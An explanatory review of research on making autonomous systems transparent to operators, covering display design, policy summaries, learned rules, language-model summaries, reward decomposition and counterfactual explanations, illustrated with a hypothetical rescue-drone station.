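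A minimal display might show the word "none" or the number of the one drone that needs attention. It has seven possible readings, so it carries at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, less than a quarter of the total. The operator can read it at a glance, but it cannot show two drones in trouble at once. If drones 4 and 5 are both losing power and the screen shows "4", the operator has no reason to check drone 5.

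If each drone's four states were equally likely, two or more drones would be in trouble 47% of the time, which no rescue station would tolerate. If each drone is in trouble only 2% of the time, the figure falls to about 0.6%. That may understate the risk, because it assumes that the drones fail independently, and all six run the same policy in the same weather. A squall or a bad nightly update could put several of them in trouble together, just when the operator most needs a full picture.

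A small addition, such as a mark for "and others", raises the number of possible readings to 13 and the maximum to 3.7 bits. A row of six lights, each lit when its drone is in trouble, has 64 patterns, carries at most 6 bits, and shows exactly which drones are in trouble. But on the morning of the ferry lane, all six lights would have stayed dark because nothing was wrong with any of the drones, and the operator also needed to know where the drones were going and why.

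### Goals, reasons and projections

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory present a model for deciding what such a display should contain. The model sorts the information into three levels adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Their "agent" is software that acts with some independence, such as a planning program or a robot's controller.

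*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes two experimental displays that follow the model. The first, IMPACT, is for an operator directing unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles that protect a coastal base. Its software proposes a plan A and a slightly worse plan B. The second is for the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Soldiers who may come under fire must be able to read this display at a glance.

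| Level | What the operator learns | IMPACT | Autonomous Squad Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | A map for each plan, with the vehicles it would use | An icon for the current goal |
| 2. Reasoning and constraints | Why the agent chose these actions, and what limits or helps it | Larger icons for faster vehicles; criteria in order of their weight in the choice | An icon for the factor that weighed most |
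| 3. Projection and uncertainty | Likely outcomes, the chance of success, and how uncertain these are | Time to goal beside each vehicle; a circle for each plan that sits higher the better the plan meets a criterion | Squares beside a battery symbol for the energy the robot expects to lose |

The second level puts reasons on the live display, so it combines two things the National Academies committee separates, display transparency and explanation. This is workable because the reasons are brief. Chen and colleagues give the example of a map on which vehicles with the right equipment look solid and the others look faint. When the software sends a distant vehicle instead of a closer one, the operator can see at once that the closer one could not do the job.

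The transparency levels do not have to build on one another as Endsley's levels of situation awareness do. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. On the rescue screen, the drones' next destination and the charge they will have left on arrival would be enough to support a quick decision. But the screen would then omit level 2, the reason for the choice, which was the earlier finds near the lane. An operator who saw that reason and knew where the reports of those finds came from could have recognised its weakness.

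All three levels are meant to help operators accept the agent's plans when the plans are right and override them when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues do not expect more transparency to mean more trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Experiments on whether the levels improve performance have given mixed results. The results depend on a display's layout as well as its content. The first IMPACT display stacked the pie charts for the two plans vertically, so participants had to compare features one after another, and they hardly used the map. The redesign put both plans on the same scales and moved more information onto the map.

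### What the robot registers about its operator

The Army model covers what the operator should know about the agent. In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) calls this robot-to-human transparency and adds robot-of-human transparency, meaning what the system detects about the operator and shows them.

Lyons divides the information about the robot into four "models", meaning bodies of knowledge that the user should have:

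- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and the broad principles it follows, including whether it may ever override a human order.
- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities in the present context and any errors.
- The analytical model covers how it turns data into decisions.
- The environment model covers the terrain, weather, threats and time limits that it has registered.

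He illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault to one who believes it is flying back to base. With the analytical model, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over more of the steering on hearing that someone has tampered with the sensors.

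Two models describe the human. The teamwork model sets out who is responsible for which task and how much the system may do on its own, and the human state model estimates the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. Even a short summary should include the division of labour. Suppose the rescue operator believes that the drones wait for approval before they enter a new search area, while the software treats thirty seconds of silence as approval. A line reading "drones proceed unless stopped" would reveal the misunderstanding, but a display of positions and charge would not. Estimates of workload and fatigue matter mostly to software that adjusts the display to the operator. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (by Holder, Huang, Lyons and colleagues) argues that teams work better the more people and agents understand of each other's capabilities, limits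 and context.

Not all of this has to be on the screen. Lyons expects operator training to convey much of the intentional and analytical models, and a summary can leave out what operators already know. If the system is retrained nightly, though, designers would have to put some of the analytical model back on the display.

### Understanding against workload

Greater transparency has had mixed effects on operators' workload. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as a display shows more, since the operator has more to read and process. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites studies in which more transparency raised workload, studies in which it made little difference, and studies in which it lowered workload because people had better access to critical information. So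 a designer has to consider which information to show as well as how much.

To calculate the trade-off, the three researchers used the **information bottleneck**, a method for compressing data while keeping what helps to predict some quantity of interest:

maximise *I*(*Y*;*Z*) − β *I*(*X*;*Z*)

Here *X* is the full information, *Z* is the condensed version, and *Y* is what someone wants to predict from it. *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the *complexity* of the condensed version, the number of bits about *X* that it retains. *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is its *informativeness*, the number of bits about *Y* that it retains. The number β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity, so a larger β leads to a coarser condensed version.

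For the drones, *X* is the state of all six and *Y* could be which of them are in trouble. If each has a one-in-four chance of trouble, *Y* carries 4.9 bits. With β = 0.1, a screen that shows every drone's full state scores 4.9 − 0.1 × 12 = 3.7. The row of lights scores 4.9 − 0.1 × 4.9 = 4.4, because it omits seven bits that don't help identify the drones in trouble. A display that always shows just the number of the lowest-numbered drone in trouble retains 2.7 bits and scores 2.4.

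In this small case, the row of lights is better than the single number for every β below 1, and a blank screen is better than both for every β above 1. A designer would choose the single number only under a fixed limit, for example if the operator could attend to no more than three bits. Sanneman and colleagues suggest using their findings in a similar way. The designer would decide on the highest acceptable workload, find the corresponding complexity, and make the summary as accurate as possible at that complexity. The best display also depends on the choice of *Y*, and the lights lose much of their advantage once *Y* includes where the drones are heading.

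The method is useful only if bits correspond to something people experience, and the researchers tested this with volunteers recruited online. In one task, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and +1. The rewards either fell steadily with distance from the best square (a graded grid) or followed no pattern (a random grid). Participants saw a simplified heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features of the reward by importance, drew the best route they could find from a start to a goal, and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental workload.

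The researchers also needed maps that were equally complex but less accurate, so they made some that grouped squares by row or column regardless of reward. They measured inaccuracy as *distortion*, the average squared difference between the true reward *Y*_i of each square and the best estimate Ŷ that the map allows:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ (Ŷ(*Z*_i) − *Y*_i)²

They preferred this to a count of bits because it gives more weight to large errors than to small ones. A second task used colours instead of squares. Participants planned a route through a field of coloured samples, and the reward depended, either smoothly or in jumps, on how much blue a colour contained.

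After exclusions, 45 people remained in each task. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Task | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Graded grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
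| Colours, reward in jumps | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

In all four conditions, people ranked the features worse when the summary was less accurate. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, reaching significance in only one of the four separate tests. When the researchers pooled the two versions of each task and adjusted for some people rating everything as harder than others do, the link was significant for both the grids and the colours. Route quality in the colour task was still not reliably related to distortion. The researchers suspect that random guessing often produced good routes, and that participants struggled because the heat map was separate from the field they had to cross. For the drones, this favours drawing the summary on the sea chart itself.

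The conditions in this experiment differ from those in a control room. Participants studied a fixed map with no time limit, whereas the rescue operator follows six moving drones. The researchers also had the true reward function and could measure every summary against it. Nobody at the rescue station has a true account of what the policy has learned, so engineers there could calculate how much a display distorts the battery levels, but not how much a summary distorts the policy's reasons.

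### Showing how uncertain a projection is

A condensed display often makes the system look more certain than it is, because uncertainty is easy to leave out. Numbers alone convey it poorly. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, yet it cuts the risk of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. Wording also affects decisions, as people tend to gamble when a choice is presented as a loss and play safe when the same choice is presented as a gain.

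Chen and colleagues found the research on displays of uncertainty unclear but drew some general principles from it. Designers should consider showing ranges instead of single probabilities and prefer graphics to numbers, and operators need special training to interpret extreme values. For military work, they also advise showing the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. This keeps the wording consistent but not neutral, since the same research suggests that describing outcomes in terms of success steers people towards the safer option.

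Some experiments support the preference for graphics. Cha and colleagues describe one by Finger and Bisantz in which people had to decide whether an icon represented something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). The icon was more degraded when the classification was less certain. People who saw only the degraded icons identified them better than people who also saw probabilities. In a prototype for identifying aircraft as threats, Riveiro and colleagues showed uncertainty about position with red circles and uncertainty about sensor values with the thickness of a yellow line. Users of that display needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification.

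Both Army displays draw uncertain things faintly. On the squad robot's display, one solid and one faint square beside the battery symbol mean that the robot will certainly lose one level of energy and may lose a second. IMPACT fades vehicles whose capabilities or arrival times are uncertain, shows uncertain plan ratings as hollow circles, and gives the reason in yellow text at the same height on the screen. Results from the IMPACT work indicated that marking an outcome as uncertain helps even without a number, especially if the display can show the reason, such as the unknown condition of the road near the east gate.

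Visual codes can also conflict. A faint vehicle means "uncertain" on the IMPACT display, but it meant "unsuitable for this task" in the earlier example of the distant vehicle. The 2014 plans for the squad robot would have made uncertain items more opaque. A rescue operator who had learned one of these codes could misread another under pressure.

A display needs to mark old data as old. Otherwise, when a drone loses contact, the icon at its last reported position looks exactly like a live one. Chen and colleagues describe a display that marks the point where contact was lost with a red cross and a time, and uses lines to show where the vehicle was going and where its program will now send it.

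### Limits that nobody has measured

Some limits are easy to show on a display. Fuchs and colleagues' display for drone swarms, reproduced by Cha and colleagues, shows areas a drone has covered as dark, areas it has yet to cover as light, and areas beyond its battery range without shading. A yellow line marks the stretch where the drone could reach its next point but not get home, and a red line marks the stretch where it could not reach that point. An operator can see well in advance that a drone is approaching its limit.

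This works because engineers can measure charge and calculate range. Lyons also wants robots to report other limits, such as their sensors being less reliable at detecting signs of life in mountains or from higher altitudes. A robot can report this only if someone has already tested its sensors in those conditions.

A learned policy has no gauge of its own competence. Training does not determine what it will output in situations unlike the training examples. The same is true of any confidence score the network produces, because the score comes from the same weights and data. A policy can therefore be operating outside the conditions it was trained on while every figure on the operator's screen looks normal.

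In a staged example, Cha and colleagues report, the simulated squad robot sometimes mistook one action for another. When the soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, the robot classified this as taking cover from incoming fire and responded to that instead. It registered no uncertainty, so its display had no faint square to alert the operator. One version of the display, however, included the observations behind the robot's choice, such as "squad lying down", and an operator who could see the obstacle could use these to work out where the robot had gone wrong. In the IMPACT experiments, the operator also had information that the software lacked. Reports on weather, roads and the sea arrived during each trial, and in three of the eight trials they made plan B better than plan A, which the software had recommended.

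Engineers could give the rescue drones a separate check that compares each new situation with the training records and warns, for instance, that only three of the last ten thousand searches took place in similar wind. The check would detect unfamiliar weather but not the possible mistake about the ferry lane. The records contain more finds there than almost anywhere else, so the check would rate the lane among the most familiar water on the chart. If those finds only reflect where passengers happen to look, the operator's best chance of noticing is to see "many earlier finds nearby" on the screen and ask who reported them.

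## Summarising how the system behaves across situations

A state summary shows that the drones favour the ferry lane only after they have chosen to go there. An operator who had known of this tendency before the shift could have asked about the earlier finds while there was still time. A **policy summary** is a small set of examples or rules that shows how a system behaves across many situations. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) described giving users such a summary as a key capability that intelligent systems lacked.

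The simplest way to show how a system behaves is to replay recordings of it at work. But Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that much of a recording is dull, such as an hour of a self-driving car sitting in traffic, and that a bored viewer may miss the few moments that matter. Sports scouts solve the same problem with short videos of a player's best moments. A policy summary can work similarly, but it should also include the system's failures.

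### Picking the clips

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm relies on estimates that many learning systems produce anyway. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the system's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

*I*(*s*) = max_a *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min_a *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*I Don't Think So* (2021) illustrates this with a car that has reached its motorway exit. The situation is important because missing the exit would mean a long detour. A turn in a city matters little if the next turn leads to the destination just as quickly.

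The algorithm builds its summary while the policy runs in a simulator:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current situation.
2. It adds the situation if the summary still has room. If the summary is full, the new situation replaces the least important one there, provided that it is more important.
3. It saves a clip of the steps before and after, because a single moment means little without context.
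4. It adds nothing more for a fixed number of steps, so that clips do not overlap.
5. It stops after a set number of simulations.

Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips, each with 40 steps, ten of which came after the important moment. Because the algorithm stores only the best clips so far, it can run while a system is training without adding overhead. This would suit a station that retrains its drones every night.

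The most important situations may all look alike, in which case an operator learns little more from five clips than from one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it if the new situation is more important. An unusual situation of moderate importance can then stay in the summary.

### Choosing a player for Pac-Man

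Amir and Amir tested the summaries on the maze game Mrs. Pacman, in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. They trained three programs for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 respectively. Participants watched summaries of two programs at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

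In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, randomly chosen clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better program were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people who compared the weakest program with the strongest, perhaps because the strongest took more risks early on. HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game programs.

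The second experiment, with 48 people, gave clearer results. HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips in every comparison. In the hardest comparison, between the two weaker programs, the diverse variant raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold over HIGHLIGHTS. It made no significant difference in the other two comparisons.

In the second experiment, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

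Choosing the better of two players is also easier than the rescue operator's task of predicting what one system will do next. Amir and Amir left prediction for later work. They noted that participants sometimes based a choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching the player, and recommended telling viewers how likely each situation is. They also suggested that people comparing two agents might learn more from situations where the agents act differently.

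### How the ferry lane drops out

Suppose the drones meet four situations in simulation, each with three possible actions, and the summary has room for two clips.

| Situation | Estimated value of each action | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm near the ferry lane | Search the lane first 8.0; last known position first 7.9; split up 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Squall ahead | Fly around it 6; fly through it 1; wait 5 | 5 |
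| Low charge | Return now 9; finish this stretch first 8.5; keep searching 2 | 7 |
| Choice of altitude | Low 4; medium 4; high 3.5 | 0.5 |

The algorithm keeps the clips of the low charge and the squall. Both are worth watching, but neither shows the ferry lane. If the algorithm kept a third clip, it would show the choice of altitude. By the system's estimates, where the search begins makes little difference.

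Those estimates come from the same records as the habit. Suppose the records overrate the lane, and searching it first is really worth only 2. The true gap between the best and worst actions would then be 7.9 − 2 = 5.9, enough to replace the squall in the summary. The algorithm does not detect this because it calculates importance from the incorrect estimates.

Amir and Amir acknowledged that a poor agent may fail to recognise situations that people would consider important, and they proposed combining the estimates of several agents. That could correct errors that only one agent makes, but it would help little at the rescue station if all the agents had learned from the same records.

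The measure also depends on actions that the system would never take. If engineers added the option of ditching the drone in the sea, worth 0 in every situation, the four importances would become 8, 6, 9 and 4. The alarm near the ferry lane would then replace the squall in the summary, although nothing about the search had changed. Amir and Amir suggested measures that account for how the values vary across all the actions.

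Choosing diverse situations might keep the ferry lane in the summary, but only by luck. If the drones meet the situations in the order of the table, the alarm and the squall fill both places first. The squall and the low charge both involve a drone in danger, so the algorithm may treat them as similar, in which case the low charge replaces the squall. The alarm keeps its place unless the choice of altitude, at 0.5, is similar enough to compete for it.

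*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers other ways of choosing situations. Some summaries are made of landmarks, which are milestones the system tries to reach. Other work looks for the situations that most affected training, which might lead the rescue engineers to the old reports from ferry passengers. None of the clips would show those reports.

### Examples that reveal the objective

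Another approach is to choose examples that let a viewer work out the system's objective. The viewer can then predict behaviour in situations the examples don't show. Huang and colleagues took this approach with robots. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, a review by Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), describes the aim as a robot that expresses its objectives and lets users anticipate its behaviour correctly.

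Inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy, while the inverse starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In its Bayesian form, the viewer begins with a belief about the objective and revises it after each example:

P(objective | example) ∝ P(example | objective) × P(objective)

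Suppose the rescue operator is 90% sure that the drones are trying to find the missing person quickly, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are trying to spot as many people in the water as possible. In one clip, the missing person is far out at sea, but the drones fly to a crowded beach. If this behaviour has a 5% chance under the first objective and an 80% chance under the second, the operator's belief in the second should rise from 10% to 64%, since 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64. A clip of the drones searching empty water at the person's last known position would leave that belief at 10% if the behaviour is equally likely under both objectives. A program choosing examples in this way would therefore pick the beach clip.

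A method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) starts from the user's current belief about the reward and selects the demonstrations that best align that belief with the best behaviour. A related approach, machine teaching, assumes a particular kind of student and looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that would teach it. Starting from the user's belief is close to the National Academies committee's suggestion of using the operator's prior understanding as a benchmark, though the program would still have to determine what the operator believes.

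This approach can reveal when drones exploit their objective, such as by counting swimmers, but it is poor at revealing errors caused by accidents of the data. If the drones' objective really is to find the missing person quickly, but they overrate the ferry lane, the clips would lead the operator to the correct objective. The operator would then expect the drones to search wherever the person is most likely to be, and would be surprised when they went to the lane.

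The choice of examples also depends on how viewers reason. Some may expect the system to repeat what it did in the most similar clip, rather than infer an objective. They would learn more from clips spread across many kinds of weather and alarm than from one revealing trip to the beach. So engineers need to test a summary on the people who will use it, and those people may notice faults too. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, argue that involving a human user in evaluating an agent can help guard against harm from failures in its training.

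### Rules built from named conditions

Words can describe a pattern that a viewer would otherwise have to piece together from clips. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) developed algorithms that let robots describe their own policies and answer general and specific questions from the people working with them. They applied the algorithms to controllers with hand-written rules and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including deep neural networks. They intended the descriptions to help non-experts find faults.

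Such descriptions need a vocabulary of named conditions, each of which is true or false in any situation. To answer "When do you search the ferry lane first?", a program can collect the logged situations in which the drones searched it first. It then looks for a short combination of conditions that holds in those situations and no others.

Suppose the engineers have named three conditions: the lane is within five kilometres of the last known position, it is daylight, and the wind is strong. The logs show that the drones searched the lane first whenever it was near and it was daylight, whether the wind was strong or light, and never otherwise. Wind makes no difference, so the program drops it and returns the answer, "When the lane is within five kilometres and it is daylight."

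The mention of daylight in that answer gives the operator a useful reason to suspect the records, because currents carry people towards the lane at night too, but ferry passengers can see them only by day. Another possible explanation is that the drones' own cameras work better in daylight. A viewer would have needed to watch many clips, from both day and night, to notice the same pattern.

The weakness of this approach is that the program can only describe behaviour using conditions someone has already named. If nobody had named the ferry lane, the program could not include it in a rule. Engineers are least likely to have named the conditions behind a pattern they did not foresee. For such a pattern, the program might find no short rule that fits, or it might use a condition that happens to correlate with the behaviour, such as distance from the harbour.

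*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) presents a framework meant to ease this limit. A language model interprets the user's question, and the answer lists the conditions associated with an action. The framework includes techniques for defining, extending and refining these conditions. It also converts the explanations into rules that a computer can run, so that researchers can measure how well the rules represent the policy without relying entirely on human judges, who may be biased. The researchers tested the framework in three simulated environments and on a telecommunications task, and the rules performed satisfactorily on some of the tasks.

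A test of this kind on archived alarms would show the operator how far to rely on the daylight rule. The engineers could also look for a condition they had not named in the alarms where the rule failed.

Engineers can also use language during training. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between writing rules with the help of a language model and training the system to learn a new policy guided by those rules. The method works even when no rule in words can describe the whole policy. In three studies with human participants, the learned rules significantly improved people's performance on the tasks. Because the rules helped to shape the policy, they are more likely to describe it accurately than rules fitted afterwards, but they don't explain the parts of the policy that words could not capture.

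### Letting a language model watch the recordings

A language model can also write the whole summary, without a fixed list of conditions. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) proposed this in *SySLLM*, partly because people's interpretation of a policy in earlier experiments had depended heavily on which clips they saw. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and tested it on nine agents in simple grid worlds and a game inspired by Minecraft.

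A captioning program first turns everything the agent observes and does into sentences, for example that it faces a locked door and moves forward. For the grid worlds, the researchers logged 50 episodes per agent. A language model then reads the log and a description of the task, and writes a summary. If the log is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries. The model writes several versions, and the method converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then chooses a version at a moderate distance from the average, because versions close to the average tend to be too general and distant ones too specific.

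Researchers trained one agent to unlock a door in as few steps as possible. It could see only a three-by-three patch of its grid. The summary of its behaviour described a habit of following the right-hand wall, which was not part of its training objective, and of reacting only to nearby objects. This summary is useful to an operator because it reveals both an unforeseen habit and a limit on what the agent can see.

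To check the summaries, the researchers asked graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own. With half marks for partial matches, the language model's summaries covered 84% of the points the students had made, and the students supported 84% of the points in the model's summaries. Some of the unsupported points were invented. For example, every student rejected one summary's claim that the agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on adjacent squares.

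The researchers then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people recruited online. Participants rated the text higher on all eight measures, including clarity and usefulness, and 75.5% preferred it. They also had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary. Neither kind was significantly better than the other for any of the three agents, although people who had read the text were more confident about the short-sighted agent.

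These results show that people like reading a summary, but not that a summary helps them understand more than clips do. Some participants praised the text for explaining *why* an agent turned where it did. The language model had no access to the agent's weights or value estimates, so any reason it gave was a guess based on the log. A language model summarising the rescue drones' behaviour might well write that they search the ferry lane because currents carry people there. That would sound sensible, so the operator would have no reason to ask about the passengers.

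Summaries can also miss rare behaviour. A habit that appears in one episode out of a hundred has about a 60% chance of never appearing in a log of 50 episodes, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. If the captioning program doesn't mention the ferry lane, the language model has no information about it.

### When several machines choose together

Six drones are harder to summarise than one if each chooses its own route. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each drone's most likely plan side by side may not show what the drones most often do together. Suppose two drones both search the ferry lane in 30% of alarms. In another 35%, the first searches the lane and the second searches the last known position, and in the remaining 35% they do the reverse. Each drone searches the lane in 65% of alarms, so the side-by-side summary sends both there, although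 they split up in 70% of alarms.

In a study, 20 people each used two summaries, a side-by-side version and a new one that takes coordination into account. They rated the new summary slightly higher for completeness, but their other ratings did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. At the rescue station, the mistake in the side-by-side version could lead an operator to believe that both drones would go to the lane, and so to send a third to the last known position when one of the two was already on its way there.

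## Explaining why the system chose one action

A single decision may still surprise an operator who has read a good policy summary. The operator will then usually ask a contrastive question, such as why the drones flew to the ferry lane and not to the last known position. The alternative comes from the operator's mental model, and the right answer depends on it. Explaining why the drones didn't fly to the last known position might require an answer about earlier finds, while explaining why they didn't return to base might require one about battery charge. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) cites AI researcher Tim Miller's argument that people find contrastive explanations easier to understand.

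An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. Each technique therefore has to pass a test of **faithfulness**, the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the decision.

### Splitting the value by aim

Many learning systems choose the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*), their estimate of total future reward. That single number gives no reason. If a racing program swerves, the number does not show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that engineers often build a reward by adding up separate parts. If they keep the parts separate during training, the system learns one value for each reward type *c*:

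*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

The system still picks the action with the highest total. The reasons for preferring action *a*₁ to action *a*₂ are the differences between the parts:

Δ_c = *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₂)

Suppose the rescue drones' reward has three parts, and one alarm produces these values:

| Aim | Ferry lane first | Last known position first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
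| Finding the person | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Saving battery | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Avoiding collisions | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |

The lane is worse for the batteries and riskier, and the drones go there because they expect a better chance of finding the person.

With many reward types, such a list becomes too long to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It contains the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds that of all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 0.8, so the +2.0 advantage is enough by itself. The explanation also contains the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why every listed advantage was needed. In this case one disadvantage is enough, and the method picks the larger, so the operator could read "better chance of a find, despite the extra battery use".

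If the advantage in finding the person were only 0.6 and an earlier arrival added 0.5, neither alone could outweigh the total disadvantage of 0.8, so the explanation would list both. It would also list both disadvantages, because if the earlier arrival were left out, the battery's 0.5 alone would not cancel the remaining 0.6.

None of this explains why the system expects more finds at the lane. The +2.0 would be the same whether the system had learned it from currents or from watchful ferry passengers. The 2025 *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* holds that the type of reward an agent seeks is sufficient to understand its choice, while the 2022 survey of the same title concludes that people need further explanation before they can act on it. The ferry lane supports the 2022 view, because the operator would correctly learn that the drones expect more finds but still not know whether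 to call them back.

### When the parts describe a different policy

The parts can also be wrong as forecasts. During training, each step moves *Q*_c(*s*, *a*) towards

*r*_c + γ *Q*_c(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r*_c is the reward of type *c* just received, *s*′ is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and *a*′ is the action that the calculation assumes will follow. Everything depends on the choice of *a*′.

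One older method calculates each part of the value as if the next action will be the best one for that part alone. For the drones, the value for finding the person would be calculated as if they search until the batteries are empty, and the value for saving battery as if they fly straight home, but no policy does both. In a small grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues watched an agent trained this way stand directly below a treasure and push against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the part for gold still included gold that the agent could collect later.

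A second method, SARSA, uses the action the system actually takes next in training, including the random actions it tries in order to explore. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a consequence of this, found in a study with 124 people who were not AI experts. The agent, which played a simple strategy game, predicted heavy losses from damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had attacked friendly units at random while exploring, but after training it appeared to do so only when it had no other option. Eight participants noticed the odd predictions, and all eight had seen bars showing the separate values. The bars were faithful in that the agent did use those numbers to choose its actions, but an operator who read them as a forecast would have expected damage that was not going to happen.

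Juozapaitis and colleagues preferred a third rule, in which *a*′ is the action with the highest *total* value. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values if the system stores a separate value for every situation and action. They gave no proof for neural networks but ran experiments. In the grid world, where they could calculate the true values, the network's estimates came very close.

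The separated values also helped researchers check a program that learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the landing pad, its choices depended almost entirely on speed and distance to the pad, for which the designers had added small rewards to guide learning, and very little on the penalty for crashing. Staff at a rescue station would want to know if their drones had learned to save people only as a by-product of something else.

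Engineers have to separate the rewards before training, so they cannot add this kind of explanation to a finished policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic algorithms, a large family of methods that train a policy and an estimate of its value together.

### The smallest change that would have changed the action

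A **counterfactual** explanation describes a similar situation in which the system would have acted differently. In the usual form, it is the situation *s*′ closest to the actual one, *s*, among those where the policy chooses another action:

minimise *d*(*s*, *s*′) such that π(*s*′) ≠ π(*s*)

Elashkin and Grumberg measure the distance *d* by adding up the changes in all numerical variables and counting one for each change of category, such as day to night. Their program checks the policy's action in every situation one step away, then two steps away, and so on until the action changes. The program needs no access to the policy's weights.

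The daylight rule from the drones' logs has a limit of five kilometres. If an alarm comes by day with the lane four kilometres away, changing day to night is one step and moving the lane to six kilometres is two, so the operator reads, "At night, they would have started at the last known position." This is true of the policy because the program checked it against the policy itself. But if the engineers had recorded distance in bands of five kilometres, moving the lane into the next band would also be one step, and the program would return both answers. The smallest change therefore depends on how the engineers divide up the situation.

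The program also reports how far the situation can vary without changing the action. For a simulated taxi beside its passenger, a well-trained policy chose "pick up" in a connected region of three situations, which differed only in the passenger's destination. For a stretch of ordinary driving, the region contained 125 situations. A small region may therefore mean that the task requires precision or that the policy's choice is fragile, and someone who knows the task has to judge which.

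Searching every situation soon becomes impractical. With 38 numerical variables, 76 situations lie one step away, 2,888 lie two steps away and 73,188 lie three steps away. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four faster methods on a system that had 38 input variables and moved bicycles between five simulated docking stations. One method trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals. The other three, all versions of RACCER, search among situations that the system could reach from its current situation or its recent past.

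| Method | Time per explanation | Input variables changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL (generator) | under a millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER (tree search) | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance (possible futures) | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind (alternative pasts) | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

A result was implausible if it broke a basic constraint, for example by putting more bicycles at a station than it could hold. The generator is fast only after more than half a day of training, and it learns from the actions of one policy, so at a drone station that retrains its drones every night, the generator would always lag behind them. The quickest search would take more than half of the minute that the rescue operator may have.

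The number of variables changed, shown in the third column, is a greater obstacle. Even the method that changed the fewest altered about 12 of the 38 on average, and an explanation that lists twelve changes does not usefully answer a person's question. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

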